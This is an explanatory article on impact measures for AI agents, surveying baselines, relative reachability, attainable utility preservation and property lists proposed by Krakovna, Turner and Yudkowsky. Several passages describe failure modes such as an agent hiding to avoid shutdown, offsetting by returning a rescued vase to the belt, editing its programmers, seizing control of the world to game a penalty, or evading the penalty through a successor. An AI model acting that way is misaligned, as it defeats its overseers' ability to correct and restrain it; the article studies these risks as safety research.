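# Desired properties of impact measures for AI agents

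## What an impact measure is and how it is built

An impact measure is a function that scores how much an AI agent's behaviour changes the world. Designers normally subtract the score from the agent's reward as a penalty, which gives the agent a reason to avoid large changes they did not ask for. AI safety researchers developed the idea because people can usually state what they want a machine to do but can hardly list everything it should leave alone. Researchers have proposed several measures since the mid-2010s, and since 2018 they have also listed properties that a good one should have.

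*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard illustration. An agent has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designers reward the agent only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because going around takes longer and the reward does not depend on the vase. The designers could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but they would then need others for shorting out an electrical socket, damaging the walls, and every other disruption the agent could cause. A reward that covers one aspect of a large environment in effect gives no weight to the others, so an agent that maximises it may cause major disruption elsewhere for a tiny gain on the task. This difficulty resembles the frame problem in classical AI, which is how to specify everything that an action does not change.

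A general remedy seems worth looking for because side effects are similar across tasks. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. Amodei and colleagues also expect side effects to be bad on average, since the current state of the world may already reflect what people want, and disruption tends to move the world away from it. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) makes a similar argument by dividing a complete reward into a task part and an environment part. Designers find the task part relatively easy to specify but often get the environment part wrong, and a penalty on large changes roughly approximates the environment part.

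### The general form

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to choose actions that earn it reward. The mathematical setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, each a full description of the situation at one moment; a set of actions; a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action; and a reward function $r$. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Researchers treat the reward function as a statement of the agent's goal and study what an agent that maximises it would do.

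One action, the null action, counts as doing nothing, and appears in formulas as $\varnothing$. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give it the same effect as turning the agent off for one time step. With these pieces, the agent's penalised reward at time $t$ is

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \lambda \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the state that follows the agent's action $a_t$, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state used for comparison. The deviation measure $d$ gives the distance between the two, and $\lambda \geq 0$ sets the weight of the impact penalty relative to the task reward. Some papers write $\beta$ or $\mu$ for $\lambda$.

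Krakovna and colleagues use two tasks to show why an impact measure should penalize irreversible actions rather than forbid them. In one, the agent must get from point A to point B quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, it must make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Both breakages are irreversible, so a rule against irreversible actions would save the vase but also forbid the omelette, however large the reward for making it. A penalty of the right size is larger than the benefit of saving a few seconds by walking through the vase, but smaller than the reward for the omelette.

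The right size for the weight $\lambda$ is a matter of judgement. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) loosely interprets $\lambda$ as the designer's belief about how far the reward might be wrong. As a working rule, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) sets the equivalent weight in its own method to the highest value at which the agent still completes its task.

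### The baseline

Suppose a household robot starts work at 10:00. At 10:05 somebody drinks the tea on the table. The robot moves a chair at 10:10 and opens a window, its latest action, at 10:15. How much has the robot changed its surroundings?

The *starting-state baseline*, $s'_t = s_0$, is the room as it was at ten, so the tea, the chair and the window all count. The *initial inaction baseline*, $s_t^{(0)}$, is the room as it would be at 10:15 had the robot done nothing since ten. The tea would be gone then too, so only the chair and the window count. In this notation, from Krakovna and colleagues, the number in brackets is the time from which the agent does nothing. The *stepwise inaction baseline*, $s_t^{(t-1)}$, is the room as it would be had the robot done nothing in place of its latest action. Only the window counts, because the robot has already been penalised for the chair. The starting-state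 baseline can reward the agent for stopping other people's changes, the initial inaction baseline can reward it for undoing its own work, and the stepwise baseline on its own misses delayed effects.

Delayed effects call for an addition to the stepwise baseline. Say the agent's latest action puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and the vase falls off the end two steps later. Just after the action the vase is still whole, so a comparison of the two states registers no breakage. By the time the vase breaks, the baseline contains a broken vase as well, and the breakage again costs nothing. An *inaction rollout* is a prediction of what follows if the agent does nothing from some state onward. The measure compares a rollout from the actual state with a rollout from the baseline state, and finds a broken vase in one and a whole vase in the other. Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single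 later time step, which is simple to compute but ignores whatever happens after that step. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at all later steps, with less weight on distant ones. They replace the value $V$ of a state with its rollout value,

$$RV(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V\big(s_{t+k}^{(t)}\big),$$

where $s_{t+k}^{(t)}$ is the state after $k$ steps of inaction. All of this presupposes that the agent can predict the consequences of acting and of not acting. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, accordingly list the agent's world model as a third component of the problem, beside the baseline and the measure.

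Both inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing has a clear meaning. Amodei and colleagues observed that stopping is not passive for a robot carrying a heavy box, and Lindner and colleagues point out that a car whose controller does nothing on a highway will probably crash. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) avoid the null action by comparing the world with one in which the AI was never turned on. To make that comparison well defined, they imagine a start-up signal that travels through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it, so that "the AI stayed off" has a probability above zero.

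Researchers disagree about what a baseline should represent. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent a safe policy, and they regard the highway case as an open problem that designers must solve before they can use impact penalties for continuous control. In the future-tasks paper, Krakovna and colleagues say that the baseline represents whatever happens by default, safe or not. If inaction has a bad outcome, they say, the agent did not cause it, and it is not a side effect. That position suits a robot standing idle while somebody else drops a vase, but it suits the car badly. Once the agent is driving, a stepwise baseline makes the crash the default, so ordinary steering counts as impact.

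### The deviation measure

The most direct way to measure deviation is to compute a distance between two descriptions of the world, but the result depends heavily on how the designers describe states. For example, a spinning fan counts as constant change if the description records the position of its blades, but not if it records only that the fan is on. Later measures mostly compare what the agent could still do from each state.

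The simplest of these uses reachability. Let $N_\pi(x;y)$ be the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from state $x$ to state $y$. The reachability of $y$ from $x$ is

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

with its own discount factor $\gamma_r$. It equals 1 if the agent is already at $y$ and 0 if the agent can never get there. With $\gamma_r = 0.9$, a state three certain steps away has reachability $0.9^3$, or about 0.73. One can then penalise *unreachability*, $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$, the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. This has an obvious flaw. Any irreversible action brings the maximum penalty of 1, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred, so an agent that has to break an egg pays nothing extra for setting the kitchen on fire.

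A finer measure looks at many things the agent might do and adds up the changes. Krakovna and colleagues call the family value-difference measures:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\big).$$

The index $x$ runs over sources of value, which may be states to reach or goals to pursue. $V_x$ is how well the agent could do on $x$ from a given state, and $w_x$ is the weight given to $x$. The function $f$ determines which differences count. Using $f(z) = \max(z, 0)$ counts only losses of ability, while $f(z) = |z|$ counts gains as well.

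Suppose an impact measure tracks how well the agent could achieve two auxiliary goals, which are goals other than its task, and gives each a weight of one half. The agent could achieve 0.9 on the first goal and 0.5 on the second from the baseline state, but 0.7 and 0.6 after its action. The differences, baseline minus actual, are 0.2 and −0.1. If increases and decreases both count, the penalty is $(0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15$. If only decreases count, it is $(0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.10$. With a task reward of 1 and $\lambda = 2$, the agent's reward after the penalty is 0.70 in the first case and 0.80 in the second.

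Turner and colleagues justify penalizing an agent for becoming more able with the example of an agent that expects its operators to shut it down. By hiding, it would gain ability on nearly every goal compared with being off, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Designers can combine either form of $f$ with any source of value.

### The measures in use

**Whitelisting.** TurnTrout, in *Worrying about the Vase*, proposed this measure in June 2018; TurnTrout is the online name of Alexander Turner, the first author of *Conservative Agency*. Designers specify which changes the agent may make, and every other change costs something. For each object the agent keeps a probability distribution over what the object is. When its action moves probability from one class to another, and the whitelist lacks that transition, the agent pays in proportion to the probability moved. Permission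 runs one way only: a licence to turn A into B does not cover turning B into A. A second version replaces the classes with points in a learned space where similar objects lie close together. It scores a change from $z_1$ to $z_2$ by its distance from the nearest permitted change:

$$\min_{(z_{\text{start}},\, z_{\text{end}}) \in \text{whitelist}} \big[\, d(z_1, z_{\text{start}}) + d(z_2, z_{\text{end}}) \,\big].$$

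**Coarse-grained comparison.** Armstrong and Levinstein give the AI the utility function $U = u - \mu R$, where $u$ is its task and $R$ the penalty. They describe each possible world $w$ by a vector $V_w$ of millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Let $X$ be the event that the AI comes on. Then

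$$R = \max_w \big| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \big|.$$

The AI estimates the probabilities itself, so nobody has to measure the quantities. They are varied to make it hard for the AI to gain great power without disturbing at least some of them. Armstrong and Levinstein put an upper bound on $u$, so that a huge gain on the AI's task cannot make up for a huge impact, and they intend $R$ to have no such bound. But this $R$ is a difference between two probabilities and cannot exceed 1, so $\mu$ must be large enough to outweigh any possible gain in $u$.

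**Relative reachability.** The sources of value are the states themselves, and only losses count:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big).$$

The relative reachability score is the average loss of reachability over all states. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate it with a small grid in which a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right. Neither push is exactly reversible, so the unreachability measure gives both a score of 1. Relative reachability gives the corner push a higher penalty because the agent can then no longer reach any state in which the box is elsewhere. Calculating the score takes a lot of computation. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) note in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* that the work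 of estimating every reachability grows with the square of the number of states.

**Attainable utility preservation (AUP).** This measure penalises changes in how well the agent could achieve a set of auxiliary goals, and it exists in two forms that are easy to confuse. Turner published the first in September 2018. It covers all computable utility functions $u$ that score the agent's history of actions and observations between 0 and 1, and its penalty for one action in a plan is

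$$\sum_{u} 2^{-\ell(u)} \,\Big|\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q_u(h_{\text{inaction}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[Q_u(h_{\text{action}})\big] \Big|.$$

In $h_{\text{action}}$ the agent follows its plan up to and including the action, then does nothing until the plan's end. In $h_{\text{inaction}}$ it stops following the plan one action earlier. $Q_u$ is how well the agent could maximise $u$ from there over a fixed number of further steps, and the weight $2^{-\ell(u)}$ shrinks as the description of $u$ gets longer. Instead of using $\lambda$, the formula divides the penalty by $N$ times an "impact unit", which is the penalty for a tiny reference action such as making one paperclip. $N$ therefore acts as a budget. This version is a theoretical ideal because nobody can compute a sum over all computable functions.

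The later papers use something far simpler. The designer picks a finite set of auxiliary reward functions, and the agent learns for each one a value $Q_i(s,a)$, the best it could do on that goal after taking action $a$ in state $s$. In the 2020 version,

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \big|,$$

where $n$ is the number of auxiliary goals. The comparison with $\varnothing$ builds in the stepwise baseline. The 2019 version divides the sum by $\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)$, the agent's total ability under inaction, instead of by $n$. For the two goals in the calculation above, that gives $0.3/1.4$, or about 0.21, in place of 0.15. Neither version needs many goals or carefully chosen ones: the 2019 experiments used 30 random reward functions by default, and the main 2020 experiments used a single one. The formula is still in use.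 *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps the absolute differences from a baseline action, extends them to arbitrary scoring functions, and adjusts $\lambda$ as the system runs to obtain guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

**Future tasks.** The reasoning behind this measure is that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues turn that into a bonus in place of a penalty. Each possible future task $i$ consists of reaching one goal state, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the best policy needs from state $s$. The bonus is

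$$r_{\text{aux}}(s_T, s'_T) = \beta\, D(s_T) \sum_i F(i)\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s_T),\, N_i(s'_T))}\Big],$$

where $F(i)$ is the probability of task $i$, equal for all goal states, and $D$ is 1 at the end of the episode and $1-\gamma$ before it. The factor $\beta$ weighs future tasks against the current one. The maximum in the exponent pairs the agent with an imaginary twin that starts from the initial inaction baseline, and the agent collects only when both have arrived. A task that would have been impossible anyway therefore earns nothing, whatever the agent does. In a deterministic environment, let the agent need $n$ steps and its twin $n'$. The agent's shortfall on that task is $\gamma^{n'} - \min(\gamma^n, \gamma^{n'})$, which equals $\max(0, \gamma^{n'} - \gamma^n)$, the term that relative reachability penalises. The two measures then create the same incentives.

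### Why a formula needs requirements

TurnTrout described an impact measure as a precaution added to a utility function, not a replacement for one. Designers would not need the penalty if they could write a fully correct reward, so it matters when the reward is wrong. Armstrong and Levinstein describe the most ambitious hope for such a measure, which is that a very powerful AI with the crude goal of making paperclips would make a few more paperclips and otherwise leave the world alone.

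An agent with the wrong goal, however, maximises the whole expression, including the penalty. It gains reward from any trick that lowers the penalty score without reducing the real disruption, and a more capable agent will find more of these tricks. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that an extremely powerful AI could get around their own proposal by taking control of the world and setting all the billions of quantities to whatever values it liked. The penalty therefore has to stop the AI before it can take control.

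Success on test examples is weak evidence that an impact measure will restrain an agent that works against it. Krakovna and colleagues call avoiding the bad behaviours they tested a bare minimum and acknowledge that there may be others they have not considered. A commenter on TurnTrout's post warned that methods which keep today's systems from breaking vases but fail for very intelligent ones could make matters worse by giving people a false sense of safety. Researchers can try to prove or refute a general requirement, such as "the agent never gains by undoing its own work", for every environment at once, including those nobody thought to test.

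## The lists of properties and who proposed them

Researchers began to set out such requirements as lists in 2018. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, wanted agents to avoid unnecessary disruption without acquiring bad incentives in the process. They proposed four criteria for a measure:

1. It penalises an effect if and only if the agent does not need that effect to achieve its objective.
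2. It separates the agent's effects from events in the environment, and penalises only the agent's.
3. It penalises irreversible effects more than reversible ones.
4. Its penalty accumulates as the agent causes more irreversible effects.

This was the first version of the relative reachability paper, from June 2018. The later version, *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, arranges the material differently.

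Each criterion is based on an example. The criterion about need comes from the vase and the omelette, and the one about the agent's own effects comes from a person eating sushi near the agent. If the baseline is the starting state, eaten sushi counts as an irreversible change, so the agent can lower its penalty by stopping the meal.

The criterion about irreversibility comes from an example in which an agent is rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. Under the initial inaction baseline the vase breaks, and a symmetric distance between states penalizes preventing a breakage as much as causing one. To avoid the penalty, the agent takes the vase off, collects its reward, and puts the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues argue that penalizing reversible effects less can help avoid this, since preventing a breakage is reversible.

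For accumulation they give an inequality. If one irreversible action leads from $S_0$ to $S_1$ and another leads on to $S_2$, then

$$d(S_2; S_0) > d(S_1; S_0).$$

Two vases have four possible states. An agent that breaks one vase can no longer reach the two states in which that vase is whole. After it breaks the other, it can no longer reach three of the four. Counting lost states gives a penalty of 2 after the first break and 3 after the second, while the unreachability measure gives 1 both times.

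### Turner's sixteen properties

Turner published a much longer list between his whitelisting proposal of June 2018 and his first version of AUP that September. He had realised that whitelisting also covers changes that people make, and he wanted to know what to require of a measure that would be safe in an arbitrarily powerful agent. No existing measure met all his standards, but he thought one could, and he designed AUP to do so. He withdrew his support for grading measures this way in July 2020.

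The last column of the table shows how Turner thought one could check each property. He credited "apparently rational" to the researcher Abram Demski.

| Property | Meaning | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-agnostic | Works with any goal and trades impact against it smoothly | Design |
| Value-agnostic | Needs no information about what humans want | Design |
| Representation-agnostic | Gives about the same score however the agent describes the world | Design |
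| Environment-agnostic | Works in any computable environment | Design |
| Natural kind | Rests on one universal, crisply defined concept | Judgement |
| Apparently rational | Needs no hacks, such as a belief the agent may never revise | Design |
| Scope-sensitive | Penalises impact in proportion to its size | Design |
| Irreversibility-sensitive | Penalises impact in proportion to its irreversibility | Design |
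| Corrigible | Never makes the agent less open to correction | Proof |
| Shutdown-safe | Penalises plans that would have a high impact if the agent were switched off partway | Design |
| No offsetting | Gives no reason to push the world back toward the baseline | Proof |
| Clinginess and scapegoating avoidance | Gives no reason to stop other people's changes, or to have others make the agent's | Proof |
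| Knowably low impact | Lets designers know the maximum impact before they switch the agent on | Design |
| Dynamically consistent | Gives no reason to get round the penalty later or through a successor agent | Proof |
| Plausibly efficient | Is computable, or has a sensible approximation, at reasonable cost | Judgement |
| Robust | Penalises every impactful action, without designers having to foresee each failure | Proof |

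### Requirements from before 2018

Much of this had already appeared in *Safe impact measure*, where Yudkowsky (2015) asked for a measure that captures changes to everything a human might care about and leaves no edge case in which a "low impact" action destroys a lot of value. The measure also had to withstand an advanced agent's search for loopholes, ideally even if the agent suddenly controlled every particle in the universe. Turner quoted from this page at the start of his AUP proposal, and his robustness property is much the same requirement. Yudkowsky also thought that a safe measure might not depend on human values, because we can easily imagine aliens devising one that we would regard as safe. Turner gave a similar reason for wanting a measure to work in any environment.

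Yudkowsky also requires that the measure not raise so many false alarms that no plan counts as low impact. None of the sixteen directly corresponds to this requirement. A measure that counts the particles an action influences fails it, because every action influences practically everything. For example, a one-gram mass on Earth accelerates the Moon by roughly $4 \times 10^{-31}$ metres per second squared.

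*Low impact*, a page Yudkowsky created on the AI alignment site Arbital, lists foreseeable difficulties rather than properties. Turner's properties rule out several of them. For example, an agent that cures cancer might keep the death rate constant by other means, which is offsetting. It might also edit its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done without it, which is an extreme form of clinginess. The page also describes abortable plans, which an agent can stop halfway with little overall impact. Turner's shutdown safety is stricter because it gives the agent no chance to run an abort procedure. Turner's list has no separate entry for some of the other difficulties. For example, if penalties grow faster than their probabilities shrink, the agent will spend all its effort on reducing tiny chances of enormous penalties.

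In 2016, Amodei and colleagues discussed several requirements without presenting them as a list. They wanted a measure that carries over to new tasks and does not make the agent resist change from other sources. They considered it a problem if the measure was sensitive to how the state is described. They also wanted agents to avoid positions from which they could easily do damage. For example, they would prefer a cleaning robot to keep its water away from delicate electronics, whatever it planned to do with the water. Neither 2018 list includes this last requirement, although AUP partly meets it by penalising gains in ability.

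### Particular effects or a total amount

The two lists from 2018 differ on what an impact measure should assess. Krakovna and colleagues start from particular effects, such as a broken vase or a broken egg, and ask whether the task requires them. Turner asks how much impact there is in total. He thought that avoiding clinginess, a property on his list, already covered their criterion of separating the agent's effects from other events, and that his two sensitivity properties covered their criteria on irreversibility and accumulation. He deliberately left out their criterion that a measure should penalise only unnecessary effects.

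He objected to the idea of "effects" because how one divides a change into effects depends on how one describes the world. He also doubted that any method could detect effects reliably across representations and environments without knowing what people value. This is a fair complaint about the wording of the criteria, but it has less force against relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues built. Like AUP, relative reachability returns a single total, and it never identifies an effect. It still depends on how the world is described, though, because designers have to decide what counts as a state.

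Turner's second complaint was that the word "necessary" hides most of the difficulty. An agent earns slightly more reward by breaking the vase, so whether the breakage is unnecessary depends on how hard the agent should pursue reward, and someone has to decide that. Krakovna and colleagues leave the decision to the balance between reward and penalty. Suppose that breaking the vase saves two steps worth one point each, that the omelette is worth 50 points, and that each breakage has a deviation of 0.5. The agent then spares the vase and makes the omelette for any $\lambda$ between 4 and 100. "Necessary" here means worth the penalty, but the designer still has to set the size of the penalty. Turner was right that the word hides a choice, though the choice is easy in this case.

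The calculation also reveals a problem that Turner did not raise. The agent is penalized for breaking the egg too, and makes the omelette because the reward outweighs the penalty. Taken literally, the criterion requires that a necessary effect carry no penalty, so weighing reward against penalty produces the right action without meeting the criterion. This matters once the agent has its reward, because any remaining penalty for a necessary effect is a reason to undo it, as happens when an agent returns the vase to the belt.

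Turner also expected the benefit of the criterion to follow from his other properties, but only part of it does. If every impact is penalized, an agent has no reason to cause one that gains it nothing. However, the other properties do not imply an exemption for the consequences that were the point of the task. If an agent cures cancer, the world's population rises and hospitals lose income, and a measure of total impact may penalize both. Arbital treats this as an open problem. Exempting everything that follows from the completed task would not work, because an agent told to paint cars pink might use paint made of self-replicating nanomachines. Exempting only the acceptable consequences would require knowledge of human values.

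Turner's reasons are stronger objections to the criterion's wording than to its aim, which has persisted. The summary of Krakovna's 2021 episode of the podcast AXRP still referred to minimising large effects that are "not absolutely necessary" for an AI system's objectives. The disagreement comes partly from different purposes. In a 2020 discussion with Krakovna, Turner said that he mostly thought about restraining agents that seek power, which he expected to be possible without giving the measure information about what things in the world mean. He agreed that avoiding side effects fully would require such information, because people care differently about a pigeon and a cat.

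### How one could check a property

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought Turner's properties were generally good but did not know how to formalise them well enough to check a measure against them with reasonable certainty. Turner replied by sorting them as shown in the table. He thought nine should be obvious from a measure's design and five can be proved, and he agreed that the remaining two are subjective.

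One of Shah's examples suggests that it isn't always obvious from a measure's design whether it satisfies a property. Suppose that an agent's utility can never exceed 1 and that doing nothing earns 0. A measure that gives a penalty of 2 to everything except inaction will keep the agent idle forever. Shah argued that this measure satisfies every property except "natural kind". It penalizes small and large impacts equally, which seems to violate scope sensitivity, but Shah counted that property as satisfied because the agent never does anything with a larger impact. Turner disagreed, even though the formula is very simple. Shah's own requirements are objectivity, safety and usefulness, and the measure fails the last because the agent never acts.

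A measure can also satisfy a property in its definition but not in practice. AUP's formula does not mention any particular environment, yet *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that existing impact measures apply only to relatively simple settings such as gridworlds, because they require the agent to observe the state of the world. For "knowably low impact", Turner asked for confidence about the size of the impact before anyone switches the agent on. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* offers a formal guarantee, but it limits how often violations occur, not how large the impact is, and the system reaches it by adjusting the penalty's weight while it runs.

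The properties that Turner considered provable need an exact statement before anyone can prove them. He was unsure what counts as offsetting. One disputed case was a cancer cure that also kills the patient at the time they would have died anyway. For robustness, he said one could so far prove only that the measure does not introduce strange behaviour that a normal agent would not show. That is much weaker than proving that it penalises every impactful action. Shah's doubt was therefore justified for the list as Turner wrote it, although narrower versions of the properties might be provable.

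### Krakovna's criteria for baselines

Krakovna's next list, published under the name Vika (2020) in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, was narrower and easier to check. She wrote that a baseline should penalise delayed effects, create no incentive for interference, and be Markovian, meaning that the agent can compute it from the previous state without knowing the path that led there.

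The initial inaction baseline is not Markovian. A household robot cannot work out from the current state of a room what the room would be like without it, unless it also tracks how long it has been running. This is inconvenient for standard reinforcement learning methods, which assume that the current state contains everything relevant. Krakovna suggested two fixes. The agent could draw a single baseline state at random from an inaction rollout from the initial state, which only requires it to predict the results of doing nothing. Or it could compare its whole policy with inaction once, at the beginning, which requires a complete model of the environment.

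Each of the three common baselines has trouble with one of these properties. The starting-state baseline creates interference, the initial inaction baseline is not Markovian, and the stepwise baseline misses some delayed effects even with rollouts. Krakovna preferred a Markovian version of the initial inaction baseline. That baseline permits offsetting, so she argued that the task reward should prevent harmful offsetting instead, by giving the agent reward for every state in which the task remains done. Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no distinct state of completion.

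Naiff and Goel did not list desired properties in their 2023 review, but their discussion of the agent's world model adds two requirements. An agent's idea of low impact should continue to match human intuition as the agent learns more about the world, and the agent should gain nothing by altering its own model so that it believes its impact is low. They also reject one of Turner's central properties. They argue that a measure has to draw on human values, because only those values determine which of the many changes that follow any action matter.

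## Independence from goals, human values, representation and environment

Value-agnosticism, which Naiff and Goel rejected, is one of four properties on Turner's list that require a measure to work without some piece of information. The other three concern the agent's goal, how it describes the world, and its environment. With a measure that had all four, designers could attach the same penalty to a kitchen robot and a trading program without reworking it. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the September 2018 post that proposed AUP, Turner ticked all four for AUP and wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had previously been sure that any measure could meet them. However, a tick could mean anything from "probably true" to "provably true", and he gave only definitions beside these four.

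### Goals

Relative reachability and AUP both have the right form to be goal-agnostic, because the designer can subtract either penalty from any task reward. The agent can then trade impact smoothly against success at the task, which it could not do under a hard constraint such as the rule that would forbid making an omelette.

An agent's behaviour can still change abruptly when the formula is smooth. Suppose an agent can do nothing, follow a careful plan worth 4 with an impact of 3, or follow a reckless plan worth 10 with an impact of 6. The careful plan beats doing nothing only if $\lambda$ is below 4/3, and it beats the reckless plan only if $\lambda$ is above 2, so no value of $\lambda$ makes the agent choose the careful plan. If the designer starts with a high $\lambda$ and lowers it, the agent does nothing until $\lambda$ falls to about 1.67, then switches directly to the reckless plan.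 A hard limit of 4 on impact would have produced the careful plan, so the rigidity that Turner disliked in constraints is sometimes useful.

Lindner and colleagues describe a milder form of the problem, in which a good weight exists but lies in such a narrow range that a designer who lowers $\lambda$ in fixed steps skips over it. Turner said in 2018 that nobody had yet named a goal that AUP could not pursue in a low-impact way. Even if that is true, the agent must also prefer the low-impact way at some setting of the penalty, and the wording of the property does not ensure this. Shah pointed out that adding his constant penalty of 2 to any smooth measure would keep the trade-off formally continuous but still stop the agent from ever acting.

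### Human values

Yudkowsky, on the page *value laden*, calls a concept value-laden if an agent would need a lot of complicated information about human goals and desires to apply it reliably. His example is an AI that has to cure cancer without important side effects. A 5% rise in a patient's thyroid-stimulating hormone probably matters little, but a 5% rise in serotonin that changes the patient's emotional state matters a lot. An AI could know exactly what both hormones do and still not know which change is important, because importance depends on what people care about.

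He also gives a reason to hope that a measure can avoid such concepts. The set of side effects that people mind has a complicated boundary, so an exact description would be long. The set of all side effects is larger but may be simpler to describe, just as a library of every possible book contains less information than a library with one particular book. Designers might therefore tell the AI to minimise all side effects and to check the remaining ones with its operator.

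Turner adopted Yudkowsky's definition. His example of a value-agnostic measure was the share of initially accessible states that are still accessible, and his counterexample was a neural network that compares two states and outputs how much "bad change" occurred. Relative reachability with equal weights is value-agnostic by this standard, but whitelisting is not, since someone has to decide which changes to permit.

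He gave two arguments for the property. First, designers want an impact penalty in case they fail to teach the AI what people value, and a penalty built on learned values could fail at the same time for the same reason. Second, a robust value-based penalty would already solve alignment, because an agent that maximised the negative of that penalty would do what people want.

The argument about shared failure depends on whether the reward and the penalty get their information about human values from the same source. Suppose each overlooks one in ten of the things people care about. If both rely on the same learned model of human values, they overlook the same tenth. If their errors are independent, both overlook only about one thing in a hundred. The argument is therefore a good reason to use separate sources, but a weaker reason to keep values out of the penalty. One separate source is a method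 that Shah and other researchers developed in 2019, which infers what people care about from how they arranged the world before the agent starts, with no further human input. Krakovna cited this method when she argued that value-agnosticism is not very important in itself. In her view, the important property is that an impact measure is easier to design than a general method for learning human values.

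The argument that a value-based penalty would solve alignment assumes, as Turner noted, that the penalty distinguishes good changes from bad ones. A measure could instead weigh each change by how much people care about the thing changed, regardless of whether they would welcome the change. An agent that minimised this measure would keep everything important as it is. It would not cure anybody's cancer, so it would not be aligned, even though the measure would contain a good deal of information about values. The argument therefore rules out only the most ambitious value-based penalties.

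AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub) raises a related difficulty. He thinks that for a penalty to make a badly chosen objective safe, it has to capture basically everything people might care about, and he does not see what the penalty would then add. A possible answer, based on Yudkowsky's library, is that a broader category containing everything people care about and much else may be easier to specify than the exact one, although the penalty would then also cover things people don't care about.

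Lindner and colleagues show how serious that drawback can be with the example of an AI that runs a chemical plant. The AI is rewarded for output and penalized for the mass of waste it releases. One reaction produces a tonne of toxic waste, and another, for the same output, produces five tonnes of oxygen. At every positive value of $\lambda$, the AI chooses the toxic reaction, or shuts the plant down if $\lambda$ is high enough. The same kind of penalty would discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air at no cost, which people would presumably welcome.

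Stuart Armstrong gave the example of a robot that can either walk round a bucket of water or kick it into a pool. The water may be ordinary, or it may have sentimental value to someone, and only human preferences distinguish the two cases. Turner replied that an AUP agent would walk round the bucket, which does no harm. Armstrong answered that some tasks require kicking the bucket, and that an agent that never risks huge harm according to any possible goal could never act. Shah had already argued that a measure is unlikely to be value-agnostic, safe and useful at once.

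### One human, P pigeons or C cats

Krakovna was more optimistic about how much a measure could detect without such information. In 2020 she argued that relative reachability and AUP can distinguish hitting a pedestrian from startling a pigeon, because hitting the pedestrian eliminates more options. Koen Holtman, who had worked on similar measures, responded with the example of an AI vehicle that has to drive over one human, $P$ pigeons or $C$ cats. People have quite specific ideas about how these lives compare, and he questioned whether designers could capture those ideas by tuning a few constants in a formula that counts lost options.

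A simple calculation suggests that Holtman was right to doubt it. Suppose the penalty is $h$ for hitting the human and $p$ for hitting each pigeon, and that penalties add up. The vehicle then hits the human if the number of pigeons, $P$, is greater than $h/p$. Many people would say that no number of pigeons justifies this, and those who accept a threshold would not derive it from the vehicle's options. Designers could adjust $h$ and $p$ until the answers looked right, but they would then be writing their values into the measure.

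Turner answered with his distinction between restraining power-seeking and avoiding side effects. He expected that restraining power-seeking would need no such detail. He thought AUP could avoid many side effects too, but not all, because some depend on values and others happen too far from the agent to affect its options. For example, if the agent breaks a vase on the other side of the planet, its calculation of what it can still achieve doesn't change.

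Turner's answer is reasonable, because resources and freedom of action help with nearly every goal, so a measure can detect a large gain in power without information about which goals people have. But it is also a large concession, because vases and pedestrians are the standard examples of what impact measures are for, and the answer implies that a value-agnostic measure cannot solve part of that problem. Krakovna agreed that designers probably cannot avoid information about human values entirely, but thought that an agent might learn it by observing the world and use it to weight different states or goals.

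Holtman also thought that power-seeking becomes catastrophic mainly when at least two parties with different goals share an environment, so anyone studying it needs a model that includes them all. Turner thought it might be enough for the AI not to gain much power itself. Holtman questioned what counts as leaving human values out of an impact measure. If an agent's penalty depends on whether its owner presses a "do not like" button, the signal is a single bit, but it carries everything the owner knows about good and bad effects.

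### Whether auxiliary goals bring values back in

The same question arises for AUP, since someone has to choose its auxiliary goals. On AXRP in 2021, Turner described his original idea as an agent that does not know the true human goal but still preserves its ability to pursue that goal later. Lindner and colleagues object that AUP and the future-tasks method both require designers to specify what the agent might want to achieve. Designers could choose auxiliary goals that reflect how much they mind different side effects, but they could get these goals wrong, just as they can get the original reward wrong.

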